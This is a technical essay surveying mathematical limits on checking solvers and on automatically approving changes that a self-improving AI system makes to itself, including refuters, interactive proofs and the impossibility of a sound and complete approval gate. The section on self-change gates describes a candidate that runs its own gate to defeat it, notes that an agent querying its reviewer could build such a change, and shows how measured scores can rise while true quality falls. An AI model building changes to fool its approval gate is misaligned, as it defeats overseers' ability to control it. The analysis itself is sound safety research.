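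To cover all lengths, Vereshchagin has to assume that every efficient solver fails, for every n, on some formula of length between n and n^c. P ≠ NP is not known to imply this, so a solver's failures could be so far apart in length that no one would ever encounter one.

The generator takes longer than the solver because Φₙ is so long. If the solver takes nᵃ steps on a formula of length n, the standard translation makes Φₙ at least about nᵃ symbols long, and running the solver on it takes n^(a²) steps. Gutfreund and colleagues bound the whole procedure by n^(d·a²), for some constant d. For example, a solver that takes n² steps needs a million steps at n = 1,000. Φₙ then has at least a million symbols, and the generator needs 10¹² steps even if d is only 1.

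The theorem rules out what Gutfreund and colleagues call Super-Heuristica, a world where NP is hard in the worst case but one algorithm does well on every samplable distribution. It doesn't rule out Heuristica, where each samplable distribution may need its own algorithm, because the theorem gives each solver its own test distribution. Their fixed distribution comes close to a single test for all solvers. It picks a program at random from the start of a list of all programs, runs it for slightly more than polynomial time, and uses its output as the test formula. For any solver, some program on the list is the generator that defeats it, and the distribution eventually includes that program. The chance of picking it shrinks as the distribution includes more of the list, so the guaranteed error rate falls towards zero, although it can fall as slowly as one likes.

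### Refuters for other problems

A refuter is an efficient algorithm that finds inputs on which a given algorithm gives the wrong answer. In the formal definition, it receives a length n, prints an input of exactly that length, and succeeds for infinitely many n. The length rule prevents a refuter with enough time from succeeding just by trying every short input until it finds a very short counterexample.

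*Constructive Separations and Their Consequences* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) shows that for most of the separations theorists hope to prove, such as P ≠ NP and P ≠ PSPACE, if the separation holds, then refuters exist for the hardest problems in the larger class. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. One of its hardest problems is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game where two players take turns setting the variables of a formula and the first player wins if the formula comes out true.

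The refuter for this game looks for the shortest game in which the solver's answer conflicts with its own answers for the two games that could follow the next move. If no shorter game has such a conflict, the solver's answers for all shorter games are correct, because the value of a finished game is easy to compute and each longer game's answer follows from those of shorter ones. Its answer for the game with the conflict must therefore be wrong. A conflict is quick to check, so finding one is an NP problem, and the refuter can use the solver to search. The solver may wrongly report that no shorter game has a conflict, so the refuter adds that question to its short list of possible errors.

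Theorists don't expect such games to have short witnesses that show who wins. The refuter can therefore produce inputs that the solver gets wrong without being able to check that the solver's answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues call this "very counterintuitive".

Refuters can be harder to find for much weaker solvers. Suppose a solver has to decide whether slightly more or slightly fewer than half the bits in a long string are ones. If the share of ones is either ½ + ε or ½ − ε, the solver needs to look at about 1/ε² bits, or around 10,000 when ε is 0.01. It is easy to prove that any solver that looks at far fewer must fail on some strings. Yet Chen and colleagues showed that, when ε is small enough, a sufficiently simple refuter for these solvers would imply P ≠ NP. The output of a simple program has a pattern, and if P = NP, a solver could learn that pattern from a few bits and answer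 correctly. So even a proof that a solver must fail on some input may give no practical way to find one.

Some refuters need no unproved assumption. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2026) gives refuters for circuits too small for their task. To decide whether an odd number of n input bits are ones, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates needs at least 3(n − 1) gates, not counting the NOTs, which is 297 for 100 bits. Given any smaller circuit, the algorithm fixes one input bit at a time and simplifies what remains. Each step either removes enough gates or exposes a flaw that leads to an input the circuit gets wrong. If the circuit shrinks to a handful of gates, the algorithm tries all the remaining inputs.

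They also handle faulty circuits with exactly 3(n − 1) gates. This is harder because a circuit may err only when some bit is 1, so an algorithm that sets that bit to 0 is left with a correct circuit. Their algorithm recognises this and tries the other value, but only because researchers know what every optimal circuit for this task looks like, which is rare. The method also works only against weak solvers, since the best lower bound for general circuits on any specific problem in NP is still about 3.1n gates.

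Finding an error can also be as hard as solving the problem. In *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds*, Li, Li and Ren (2024) consider programs that are supposed to translate one search problem into another and translate the answers back. To expose a faulty translation, a refuter must find a valid answer to the second problem that translates back into a wrong answer to the first, so it must be able to solve the second problem.

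### What no efficient program can print

Some hard problems have no refuter. The clearest example from Chen and colleagues is the problem of deciding whether a string of n bits has time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of at least n − 1. This complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a time limit. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it quickly, while a string with complexity of at least n − 1 can be shortened by at most one bit. Shuichi Hirahara proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem when the time limit grows faster than every polynomial.

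A solver that always answers no is wrong for more than half of all strings of length n, because there are 2ⁿ such strings and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹ programs shorter than n − 1 bits. A refuter would have to print one of the strings the solver gets wrong, but any string that a short, fast program prints has a short, fast description, which consists of the program and the number n. For example, if a 10,000-bit refuter prints a string of a million bits, that string has a complexity of roughly 10,020 bits, because writing down the number one million takes 20 bits. The solver would be wrong only if the complexity were at least 999,999 bits. Its answer is therefore correct for every long string that the refuter prints.

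Help from an expert doesn't remove the limit. In *Student-Teacher Constructive Separations and (Un)Provability in Bounded Arithmetic*, Carmosino and Grosser (2025) let the refuter, or "student", propose strings to an all-knowing teacher, who answers each wrong proposal with evidence against it. They proved that no polynomial-time student can use such a teacher to generate strings of high complexity for infinitely many of the time limits n^c.

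Coin tosses do help, because the argument covers only programs that don't use them. A million tosses produce a string that the solver gets wrong more than half the time, though no efficient algorithm can reliably confirm the error. The unpredictability comes from the coins rather than the program. In *Derandomization vs Refutation*, Chen, Tell and Williams (2023) proved more generally that removing the coin tosses from algorithms is equivalent to constructing, without coin tosses, inputs that defeat certain randomised algorithms.

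Chen and colleagues also found problems in NP that probably have no refuter. Their result assumes that the exponential-time classes NE and RE differ, a conjecture that also appeared in Watanabe's result on test generators. If they do differ, some problem in NP has no polynomial-time algorithm, yet no efficient program, even a randomized one, can find errors in a solver that always answers yes. In their construction, every input that this solver gets wrong contains a full table of answers to a much harder problem, so a program that could produce such inputs could also solve that problem. The theorem about SAT therefore doesn't extend to every problem in NP.

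### Why more counterexamples may not make a better solver

If P ≠ NP, a self-improving system with an efficient SAT solver will never run out of formulas that it fails on, and a dreambreaker can supply these formulas along with their solutions. But the system could repair each failure it finds without improving in any useful way. It could store each counterexample and its answer in a table, which would correct that one answer and leave its behavior on every other input unchanged. After a million repairs it would get a million more formulas right, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits.

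A more ambitious repair would build the generator into the solver, which could then recognise the generator's formulas and look up their solutions. But the new solver takes at least as long to run as the old generator, and exposing its errors requires a new generator that takes longer still. If each generator squares the exponent in the solver's running time, as in the estimate above with d = 1, a solver that starts at n² steps goes to n⁴, then n¹⁶, then n²⁵⁶. After three repairs it would need 10²⁵⁶ steps for a formula of length 10, far more than it would take to try every setting of the variables.

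The system might instead learn a general rule from the counterexamples. These theorems allow that but don't guarantee it, and Carmosino, Kabanets and colleagues proved in *LEARN-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds and Provability in Bounded Arithmetic* that it can fail when counterexamples are few. In their setting, a learner proposes a circuit, receives an input on which it is wrong, and tries again. For every constant c, there is a problem in P for which no deterministic polynomial-time learner can find a correct circuit of size n(log n)^c from far fewer than log n / log log n counterexamples. Since log n / log log n is only about five when n is a million, the result doesn't cover a learner that sees thousands.

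These formulas are also unlikely to be representative of the ones a solver handles in practice, since Φₙ describes a computation by the solver itself. A solver used to schedule trains or check circuit designs may never be given a similar formula. When a dreambreaker finds no error, that is only weak evidence that the solver is correct, since the solver may fail only at other lengths. A gate that approves changes could therefore treat a dreambreaker's output as good evidence for rejecting a solver, but could not use a dreambreaker to show that a solver is correct.

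## Mathematical results on checking answers one could not have found

A dreambreaker can show that a solver makes mistakes, but a self-improving system also has to know which of the solver's answers to accept. Some answers can be judged at a glance. When asked for the smallest x that equals both 1 and 2, *Mathematica* 4.2 returned 2. The lecture slides *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* use this example to argue that programs should return a witness with every answer. But many answers, such as "this formula has no solution", have no obvious witness. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) proposed testing such an answer by asking the same program further questions.

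### Questioning the program that gave the answer

A program checker receives an input x and may run the untrusted program P on any inputs. Under the definition in *Is Satisfiability Checkable?* (2004), it then reports either that P(x) is right or that P is wrong on some input. If P is right on every input, the checker must almost always confirm P(x). If P(x) is wrong, it must almost always report an error. If P(x) is right but P fails on other inputs, it may do either.

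Blum and Kannan's best-known checker is for graph isomorphism. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. For example, a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points with two lines at each point, but they are not isomorphic.

Suppose P outputs that graphs G and H are not isomorphic. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of them, renames its points at random, and runs P to test whether the result is isomorphic to G. P has no access to the coin toss. If G is the hexagon and H is the pair of triangles, a correct program returns yes whenever the checker chose G and no whenever it chose H.

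Suppose P is wrong, and G and H are both hexagons with their points numbered in different orders. Six numbered points can form 60 different hexagons, and random renumbering produces each of them equally often, whichever graph the checker started from. P's answer therefore matches the coin flip only half the time. Its chance of matching 20 flips in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

If P instead answers that the graphs are isomorphic, the checker uses P to find the renaming. It marks a point in G, then marks each point of H in turn and uses P to test whether the marked graphs are still isomorphic. When it finds a match, it moves on to the next point in G. For graphs with six points, this takes at most 21 questions and ends with either a renaming that the checker can verify line by line or a contradiction in P's answers.

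### Checking a matrix product

Checking can also take less work than computing when both are feasible. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) by the school method takes n³ multiplications, or 10¹² for n = 10,000. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product with about 3n² multiplications. To test whether C = AB, the verifier picks a random list r of n numbers, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r.

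Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and a program returns their product as C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the check misses it. In general, if column j of C contains an error and the other entries of r are fixed, at most one value of the jth entry makes A(Br) equal Cr. If the verifier draws each entry independently and uniformly from a million values, a wrong product therefore passes with probability at most one in a million.

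Until recently, nobody could rule out that multiplying two matrices took almost as few operations as this check. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power ω for which some method needs only about n^ω operations. Researchers had lowered the best upper bound to 2.371177, according to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), and many expected the true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the upper bound to 9/4 in October 2026 and released a matching lower bound on 24 November. OpenAI also formalised the proof that ω is exactly 9/4 in the proof checker Lean. Rafael Pass has given an independent proof of the upper bound. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extends OpenAI's proof of this bound from the complex numbers to every number system that allows addition,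 subtraction, multiplication and division.

The gap between computing and checking a matrix product therefore doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, unlike the gap between finding and checking SAT solutions, which depends on P ≠ NP. The proven gap is modest. By the bound in OpenAI's paper, any method that uses only arithmetic operations needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which for n = 10,000 is 500 million, compared with 300 million for the check. The ratio grows as n^(1/4), so multiplying n by 10,000 makes it ten times larger. The practical gap is much larger, because the methods people use need far more operations than the lower bound.

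### Repairing a program that is usually right

Freivalds' check can reject a wrong product but can't correct it. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to correct wrong answers to some problems by using the faulty program itself. Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003) explains their method for multiplication.

Suppose a program multiplies whole numbers below 128 and is wrong for at most 1/16 of all pairs. Someone needs 89 × 97, which the program may always get wrong. The self-corrector randomly splits each number into two parts that add up to it, wrapping around at 128 as a clock does at 12. For example, 89 = 30 + 59 and 97 = 110 + 115 − 128. The program then multiplies each part of 89 by each part of 97, giving 3,300, 3,450, 6,490 and 6,785 if it makes no mistakes. These add up to 20,025. Subtracting 89 × 128, which can be computed in binary just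 by shifting digits, undoes the wrapping and leaves 8,633.

Each part is equally likely to be any number below 128, so each of the four questions is random, even though the original question was not. The program answers all four correctly at least three quarters of the time. The corrector repeats the process with new splits and takes the most common result. After about 166 rounds, the chance of a wrong result is below one in a million.

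The corrector works only if the program is right for most inputs. A self-tester can establish this without an answer key by checking rules that right answers must obey. For a program that computes remainders after division by R, the tester picks random x₁ and x₂ and checks that their remainders add up to the remainder of x₁ + x₂, apart from a multiple of R. A program that always answers zero would pass this check, so the tester also checks that adding one to the input adds one to the remainder, again apart from a multiple of R. Warmbrand gives a similar tester for multiplication with remainders. It almost always passes a program that is wrong on at most 1 in 864 inputs and almost always fails one that is wrong on at least 1 in 16. A program with an error rate between these may pass or fail.

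This kind of correction requires random self-reducibility, which means that anyone can rewrite a particular question as a few random ones and combine the answers. For such a problem, a high score on random questions implies that the corrected program is reliable on every question, so a generator wouldn't need to search for hard tests. Most of Warmbrand's examples are arithmetic, including the multiplication of integers, polynomials and some matrices. SAT probably isn't random self-reducible. *Is Satisfiability Checkable?* cites a proof by Bogdanov and Trevisan that if SAT had a self-corrector that chose all its questions in advance, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level, which few theorists expect.

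### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, an untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier that runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier. If the claim is false, no prover, however powerful, has more than a small chance of doing so. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that IP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have such proofs, equals PSPACE. A prover can therefore convince an efficient verifier that the first player wins the formula game from the previous section, even though theorists expect that this claim has no short witness.

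*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains how the main technique, the sum-check protocol, can show that a formula has no solution by turning it into arithmetic. For example, a dishonest prover might claim that "A and B" has no solution, when it has one. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula becomes the product ab, so the prover is claiming that ab adds up to 0 over the four settings of a and b.

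The verifier asks the prover for the sum of ab over b = 0 and b = 1, as an expression in a. The correct expression is a, but its values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 1, not the claimed 0. The prover therefore has to send a false expression, such as 1 − 2a, whose two values add up to 0. The verifier then picks a random number, say a = 37. The false expression equals −73 there, so the prover now has to defend the claim that 37b adds up to −73 over b = 0 and b = 1. It might send −73b. The verifier picks b = 52 and calculates the original product itself, getting 37 × 52 = 1,924. The prover's expression gives −3,796, so the verifier rejects the claim.

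The prover has to send each expression before it sees the next random number. A false expression can agree with the true one at only a few points, so the verifier is very unlikely to pick one of those points. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses of three literals, the protocol takes 100 rounds, while trying every setting of the variables would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps. If the verifier picks from more than 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, it accepts a false claim with a probability below 10⁻²⁶.

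Modern SAT solvers can write out a proof that a formula has no solution, but *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) notes that these proofs can reach hundreds of terabytes. A laptop can't download a proof that large. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) addresses the same problem by letting the verifier query the proof instead of reading it.

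### Why SAT may not have a checker

An interactive proof yields a program checker only if the program being checked can act as the prover. A SAT checker can therefore give the program only SAT instances. If the program answers yes, the search from the previous section either finds a solution or exposes a contradiction. If it answers no, the checker needs an interactive proof in which the honest prover only has to solve SAT. The provers in the known proofs seemed to need to count solutions, which appears to be much harder than solving SAT. In 2004, *Is Satisfiability Checkable?* listed the existence of a SAT checker as an open question.

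Some problems thought to be harder than SAT have checkers, including the hardest problems in PSPACE. A program that solves one of these PSPACE problems can also act as the prover for its own answers. However, problems with checkers cannot be arbitrarily hard. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015) notes that for any such problem, both "yes" and "no" answers must be checkable in exponential time with a witness.

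### Models trained to prove their answers

A test score measures a model's average accuracy, but a user wants to know whether a particular answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to give both an answer and a proof that a fixed, hand-written verifier accepts. They call a model β-self-proving if it does this with probability at least β on inputs from a stated distribution. The model may fail more often on other inputs, but the verifier is sound for every input and every model, meaning that it is unlikely to accept a wrong answer.

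The experiment uses greatest common divisors. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, the model supplies the numbers 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so none can be larger than 53. A wrong answer would fail at least one of the two checks, whatever numbers the model supplied.

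Amit and colleagues trained small transformers, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's decisions | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs, with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

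After training on answers and proofs, the model gave a right answer without a valid proof for about 38% of the pairs. A gate that required proofs would have rejected these answers. Adding the first steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training examples eliminated most of these failures, and the resulting models also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the examples included.

For a self-improving system, the main advantage is that the verifier doesn't have to improve along with the solver. It would remain sound for any later version of the model, as long as the model couldn't alter it. But Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each task, and someone has to write each verifier. They warn that when a generator starts with valid proofs and builds questions to match them, the model may learn patterns specific to the generator instead of a general skill.

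Other researchers train the verifier as well. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), one model tries to convince another of an answer, whether or not it is right, and the second learns when to accept it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applies this to language models solving mathematics problems, and retrains the verifier each round on right and wrong solutions from earlier provers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has a fixed solver produce the answer and a second model rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. However, a verifier is trained on the arguments of only certain provers, so a new prover may find an argument that fools it.

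*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives a method that avoids this problem, but only when a finite list of candidate verifiers includes a correct one. The method discards every candidate that rejects a known correct solution, and accepts a new solution only if all the remaining candidates do. The correct verifier always remains on the list, so the method never accepts a faulty solution. To accept most correct solutions, it needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to the length of the list.

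### When the standard is human judgment

Classical interactive proofs require a complete mathematical description of the computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers computations that include questions to a person, such as whether each passage of a long contract is correct. It cites a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof system can handle all such computations efficiently. If the outcome depends on each of thousands of judgments, the verifier may have to check them all.

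Chen, Kalai and Xi have a method for robust computations, whose outcome stays the same when a fraction ε of the judgments change. If the prover has limited computing power, the verifier needs only about 1/ε judgments. For a contract with 10,000 passages and an outcome that tolerates 1% errors, that is about 100 judgments.

But the verdict "no passage is dangerous" isn't robust, because one passage can change it. One proposed remedy is to ask several people about each passage and take the majority answer. This protects against an occasional human mistake but doesn't make the verdict easy to check. With five people per passage, changing three of the 50,000 answers could reverse the verdict, so 1/ε would be more than 16,000. Having one person read the whole contract would take less work.

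Debate, an earlier proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, does extend to human judgment. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. Chen, Kalai and Xi object that this assumes two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. Two copies of a self-improving system would be equally capable, but they might also have the same faults.

A checker's code can be wrong even when the problem has a mathematical specification. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (Guo, Mukhopadhyay and Cukic, 2004) reports a logical error in a checker for a program that computes the largest possible flow through a network. The researchers could recognise the error because the problem has an exact definition. "Safe" has no such definition, although people can specify parts of it, such as "the program changes no files outside this folder".

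## Mathematical limits on automatic approval of self-changes

The checkers in the previous section judge one answer at a time, but a gate for self-changes has to judge a whole new version of a system, including how it will behave on untried inputs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fully automatic gate can judge every possible change correctly. Other researchers have studied gates that are allowed a few mistakes and gates that accept a change only if it comes with a proof.

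### A candidate that runs its own gate

Moser and colleagues model each version of the system as a program with a true score, which measures what its designers care about and may be impossible to compute. The gate takes the current program p and a candidate q and must always stop with a decision. It is sound if it accepts q only when q has a higher true score than p, and complete if it accepts every such q.

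The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0, even if it runs forever. Let p be a program that outputs 0, and suppose someone has a gate that is both sound and complete. The candidate q then works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, it outputs 1.

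If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, which is no better than p, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, which is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. One of these must happen because the gate always stops.

To run the gate on itself, q needs a copy of its own code. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a programmer can write a program that reconstructs its own code and computes with it. The construction of q starts from the code of the gate it defeats, just as the construction of a refuter starts from the code of the SAT solver it defeats.

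The argument works for any other score, such as the success rate on a benchmark, that depends on what a program does rather than on its text and that is higher for some programs than for others.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem. Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Once p is fixed, "scores higher than p" is such a property. Rice's theorem follows because no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program ever stops. If a gate could always tell which programs output 1, we could use it to find out whether a program M stops by submitting the program "run M, then output 1".

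The newer proof also constructs a candidate change that is bad if accepted and good if rejected. An agent that can query its automated reviewer while writing a patch could, in principle, produce such a change.

### Why search, randomness and secrecy don't help

A gate can fail even if it doesn't have to judge every candidate. Suppose it receives the program that proposes the candidates and only has to return one improvement whenever the list contains any. For any such gate, Moser and colleagues construct a list that starts with a candidate q and continues with copies of p. Candidate q runs the gate on this same list, outputs 0 if the gate returns q, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the gate returns q, it has picked a program that is no better than p. If it returns a copy of p or nothing, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

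Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a randomised gate makes the right decision at least two thirds of the time on every pair of programs. A deterministic program could go through every possible sequence of coin tosses and take the majority decision. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which can't exist.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q exists even if no one can find it. An agent may also learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past ones or from reviewers' comments. If the gate has a memory, the candidate that defeats it may differ from state to state, but every state has one. The theorems cover only computer programs, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person, and they leave open whether the person would do any better.

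### Time limits and a finite list of candidates

The guarantees hold again if the score has a time limit and the list of candidates is finite. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate considers at most B candidates, skipping any that takes too long to generate. The gate can then run p and each candidate for up to T steps and return the first candidate that scores higher than p. It returns only improvements, and it always finds one if there is one among the candidates it considers.

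The self-referential candidate fails here because it must run the gate and then answer within T steps. The gate may spend T steps just running that candidate, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The step limits can grow from one round to the next, as long as the gate can compute them in advance.

Moser and colleagues extend the method to agents acting in a simulated world with a finite number of steps, actions and observations. The extension also requires a limit on the agent's computation at each step. Probabilities and rewards must be exact fractions, because with arbitrary real numbers a program may be unable to determine whether two scores are equal.

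All these guarantees concern the measured score. The true score, which has no time limit, can fall while the measured score rises. Moser and colleagues give an example that works for any even number of tasks. With six tasks, the original program solves each one just after the time limit. Each update makes one slow answer fast and replaces another slow answer with a wrong one.

| Version | Right in time | Right but late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
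|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts all three updates. Nothing in the example is adversarial, and no program refers to itself. Whether the system has become worse depends on whether late answers are still useful. They are useful to a mathematician who can wait a week for a proof, but not to a driver who needs to brake.

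Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the time limit short for routine decisions and occasionally re-testing with a longer one. If the limit is 10 seconds and the slow answers take 11, a re-test at 20 seconds gives the four versions scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3. A system that had kept its old versions could then go back to the first. But the same problem can occur at any fixed limit, so a program whose good answers take 21 seconds could get worse without the 20-second test detecting it. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall when the source of the updates adapts to the re-test schedule.

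### Gates that may make some mistakes

A designer might accept a little risk in exchange for progress. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates how many safe changes an automatic approval gate can then let through. The false acceptance rate δ is the chance that the gate accepts a change if the change is unsafe, and the true acceptance rate is the chance that it accepts a change if the change is safe. Scrivens wants the false acceptance rates to have a finite sum over an endless run of changes, so that the system has some chance of never accepting an unsafe one. The true acceptance rates should have an infinite sum, so that the system doesn't stop improving.

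These aims conflict if safe and unsafe changes can look alike to the gate. The gate examines certain features of each change, and Scrivens assumes that any range of features that safe changes sometimes fall into is one that unsafe changes sometimes fall into as well. If no features favor "safe" too strongly, a standard inequality gives

true acceptance rate ≤ C × δ^β,

where β is less than 1, and C and β depend on how different the two groups look.

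Scrivens's main example is a gate that receives a single number for each change. The numbers follow a bell curve with mean 1 for safe changes and mean 0 for unsafe ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The separation, which is the distance between the means in standard deviations, is therefore 1. One valid choice of constants is C = 2.72 and β = 2/3, so making false acceptances 1,000 times rarer lowers the upper limit on the true acceptance rate by a factor of 100. If δ is 1/n² at step n, the true acceptance rates add up to less than 10 over infinitely many steps.

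This result covers schedules in which δ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. Some slower schedules also have a finite sum, and a gate using one of them might satisfy both conditions. Scrivens therefore also calculates a limit for finite runs that covers every schedule.

For a run of a million steps and a risk budget of 1, the false acceptance rates can add up to at most 1. Each equal increase in a step's false acceptance rate, δ, raises the chance of accepting a safe change by less than the one before, so the best plan is to spread the budget evenly, with δ equal to one in a million at every step. An unsafe change has that chance of scoring above 4.753, so the threshold is 4.753. A safe change has to score 3.753 standard deviations above its own mean to pass, which happens with a probability of 0.0000872. Over a million steps, at most about 87 safe changes are accepted on average.

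This is the expected number if all million proposed changes are safe. If only half are, it drops to about 44, and the expected number of unsafe acceptances is 0.5. Scrivens calls the safe acceptances "utility", but a safe change can still be useless, so the number of real improvements could be lower.

The result depends heavily on the separation. The same calculation gives about 3,000 acceptances for a separation of 2 and about 600,000 for a separation of 5. Scrivens measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091 for three simulated robots in a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). At those values, the ceiling is below two acceptances in a million. A better choice of features could therefore matter far more than a larger risk budget.

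### Verifying a region of safe changes

To escape these limits, Scrivens proposes verifying changes instead of classifying them. One experiment starts with a controller for a simulated robot that stays at least a distance m from every obstacle on 100 test routes. If changing the controller's parameters by a distance d never moves the robot's path by more than L × d, then every controller whose parameters are within m/L of the original's also avoids the obstacles on those routes. The gate accepts a change only if the new parameters are within this radius. With m at 0.326 and L at 44.57, the radius was 0.0073. All 200 random controllers that Scrivens tried within it were safe.

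The ball gate also accepts some changes and rejects others, but the bound does not apply to it because safe and unsafe changes do not overlap in the space it examines. Scrivens assumes that a region with no chance of containing unsafe changes has no chance of containing safe ones either, but the ball contains only safe changes. A full list of parameters determines how the controller behaves, so each point in that space is either safe or unsafe. Overlap appears only when a gate reduces the parameters to a few features, such as the 13 summary statistics that some of Scrivens's classifiers used.

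Whether the bound applies therefore depends on the information a gate examines, not on whether the gate is a classifier or a verifier. The bound doesn't cover a learned classifier that reads every parameter. Scrivens tested several of these on a controller with 240 parameters, and they still accepted many unsafe changes. One was a deep network that had classified all 1,000 of its training examples correctly. Overlap can't explain that failure, and I suspect 1,000 examples were too few to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe changes.

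The ball gate was also tested on much smaller changes than the classifiers were. Scrivens tested the classifiers on random changes with a typical length of about 0.155, 21 times the radius of the ball. The ball gate accepted no changes of that size, but it accepted all 500 when they were about 30 times smaller. Every controller in the ball was safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done just as well on those 500.

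To cover larger distances, Scrivens runs a slower, full safety test on the latest controller and, if it passes, draws a new ball around it. The safety of accepted changes then depends on that test and on the value of L, which Scrivens mostly estimated from samples. For small controllers, Scrivens can also calculate a provable value. For one with 240 parameters, this was about 13 times the largest value found by sampling, which makes the ball about 13 times smaller. On a simulated arm with obstacles, one of five runs accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks, which couldn't have happened if the estimates had been correct.

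Scrivens also used the method while fine-tuning a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The model passed a ten-prompt safety test all 42 times it was run during training. It failed a stricter 50-prompt test 20 out of 49 times, and the final model failed too. Even a working ball gate could only have preserved good behavior on the tested prompts.

### Approval by proof

A proof can justify much larger changes than a small ball allows. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it proves the rewrite useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, what is known about the environment, and a utility function that accounts for computing time. The searcher tries proof-writing programs until one proves that making a particular rewrite now gives higher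 expected utility than leaving the system as it is.

A system that keeps its current code continues to search for better rewrites, so a proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for any rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, but that holds only if the axioms are true. A false axiom about the environment could lead to a proof that a harmful rewrite is useful. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that agents of this kind must also assume how likely different environments are.

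A gate that accepts only proved improvements is sound if its proof system is sound, but it can't be complete. Suppose the current program p goes through every proof that follows from the gate's own axioms, and outputs 1 if it finds a contradiction. The candidate q outputs 1 immediately. If the axioms are consistent, p runs forever and q is an improvement. To prove that q is an improvement, the gate would have to prove that its own axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

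Moser and colleagues show that every gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. A program could list every pair of programs the gate will ever accept by generating one proof after another. But no program can list all the true improvements, because it would have to recognise every old program that never outputs 1. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs were too long to find in the time it had.

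Schmidhuber argues that these limits shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. I don't find this convincing, since engineers adopt most software changes after testing them, without proof that they help. Recent systems named after the Gödel machine also evaluate their rewrites by test scores.

### Trusting a successor

A system that rewrites its own proof searcher creates a successor that will make its own decisions. The original system usually can't predict those decisions in detail, because if it could, it would already be as capable as its successor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle, and calls reliable reasoning about such successors Vingean reflection. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry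 Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew from the way it searched that it was trying to win.

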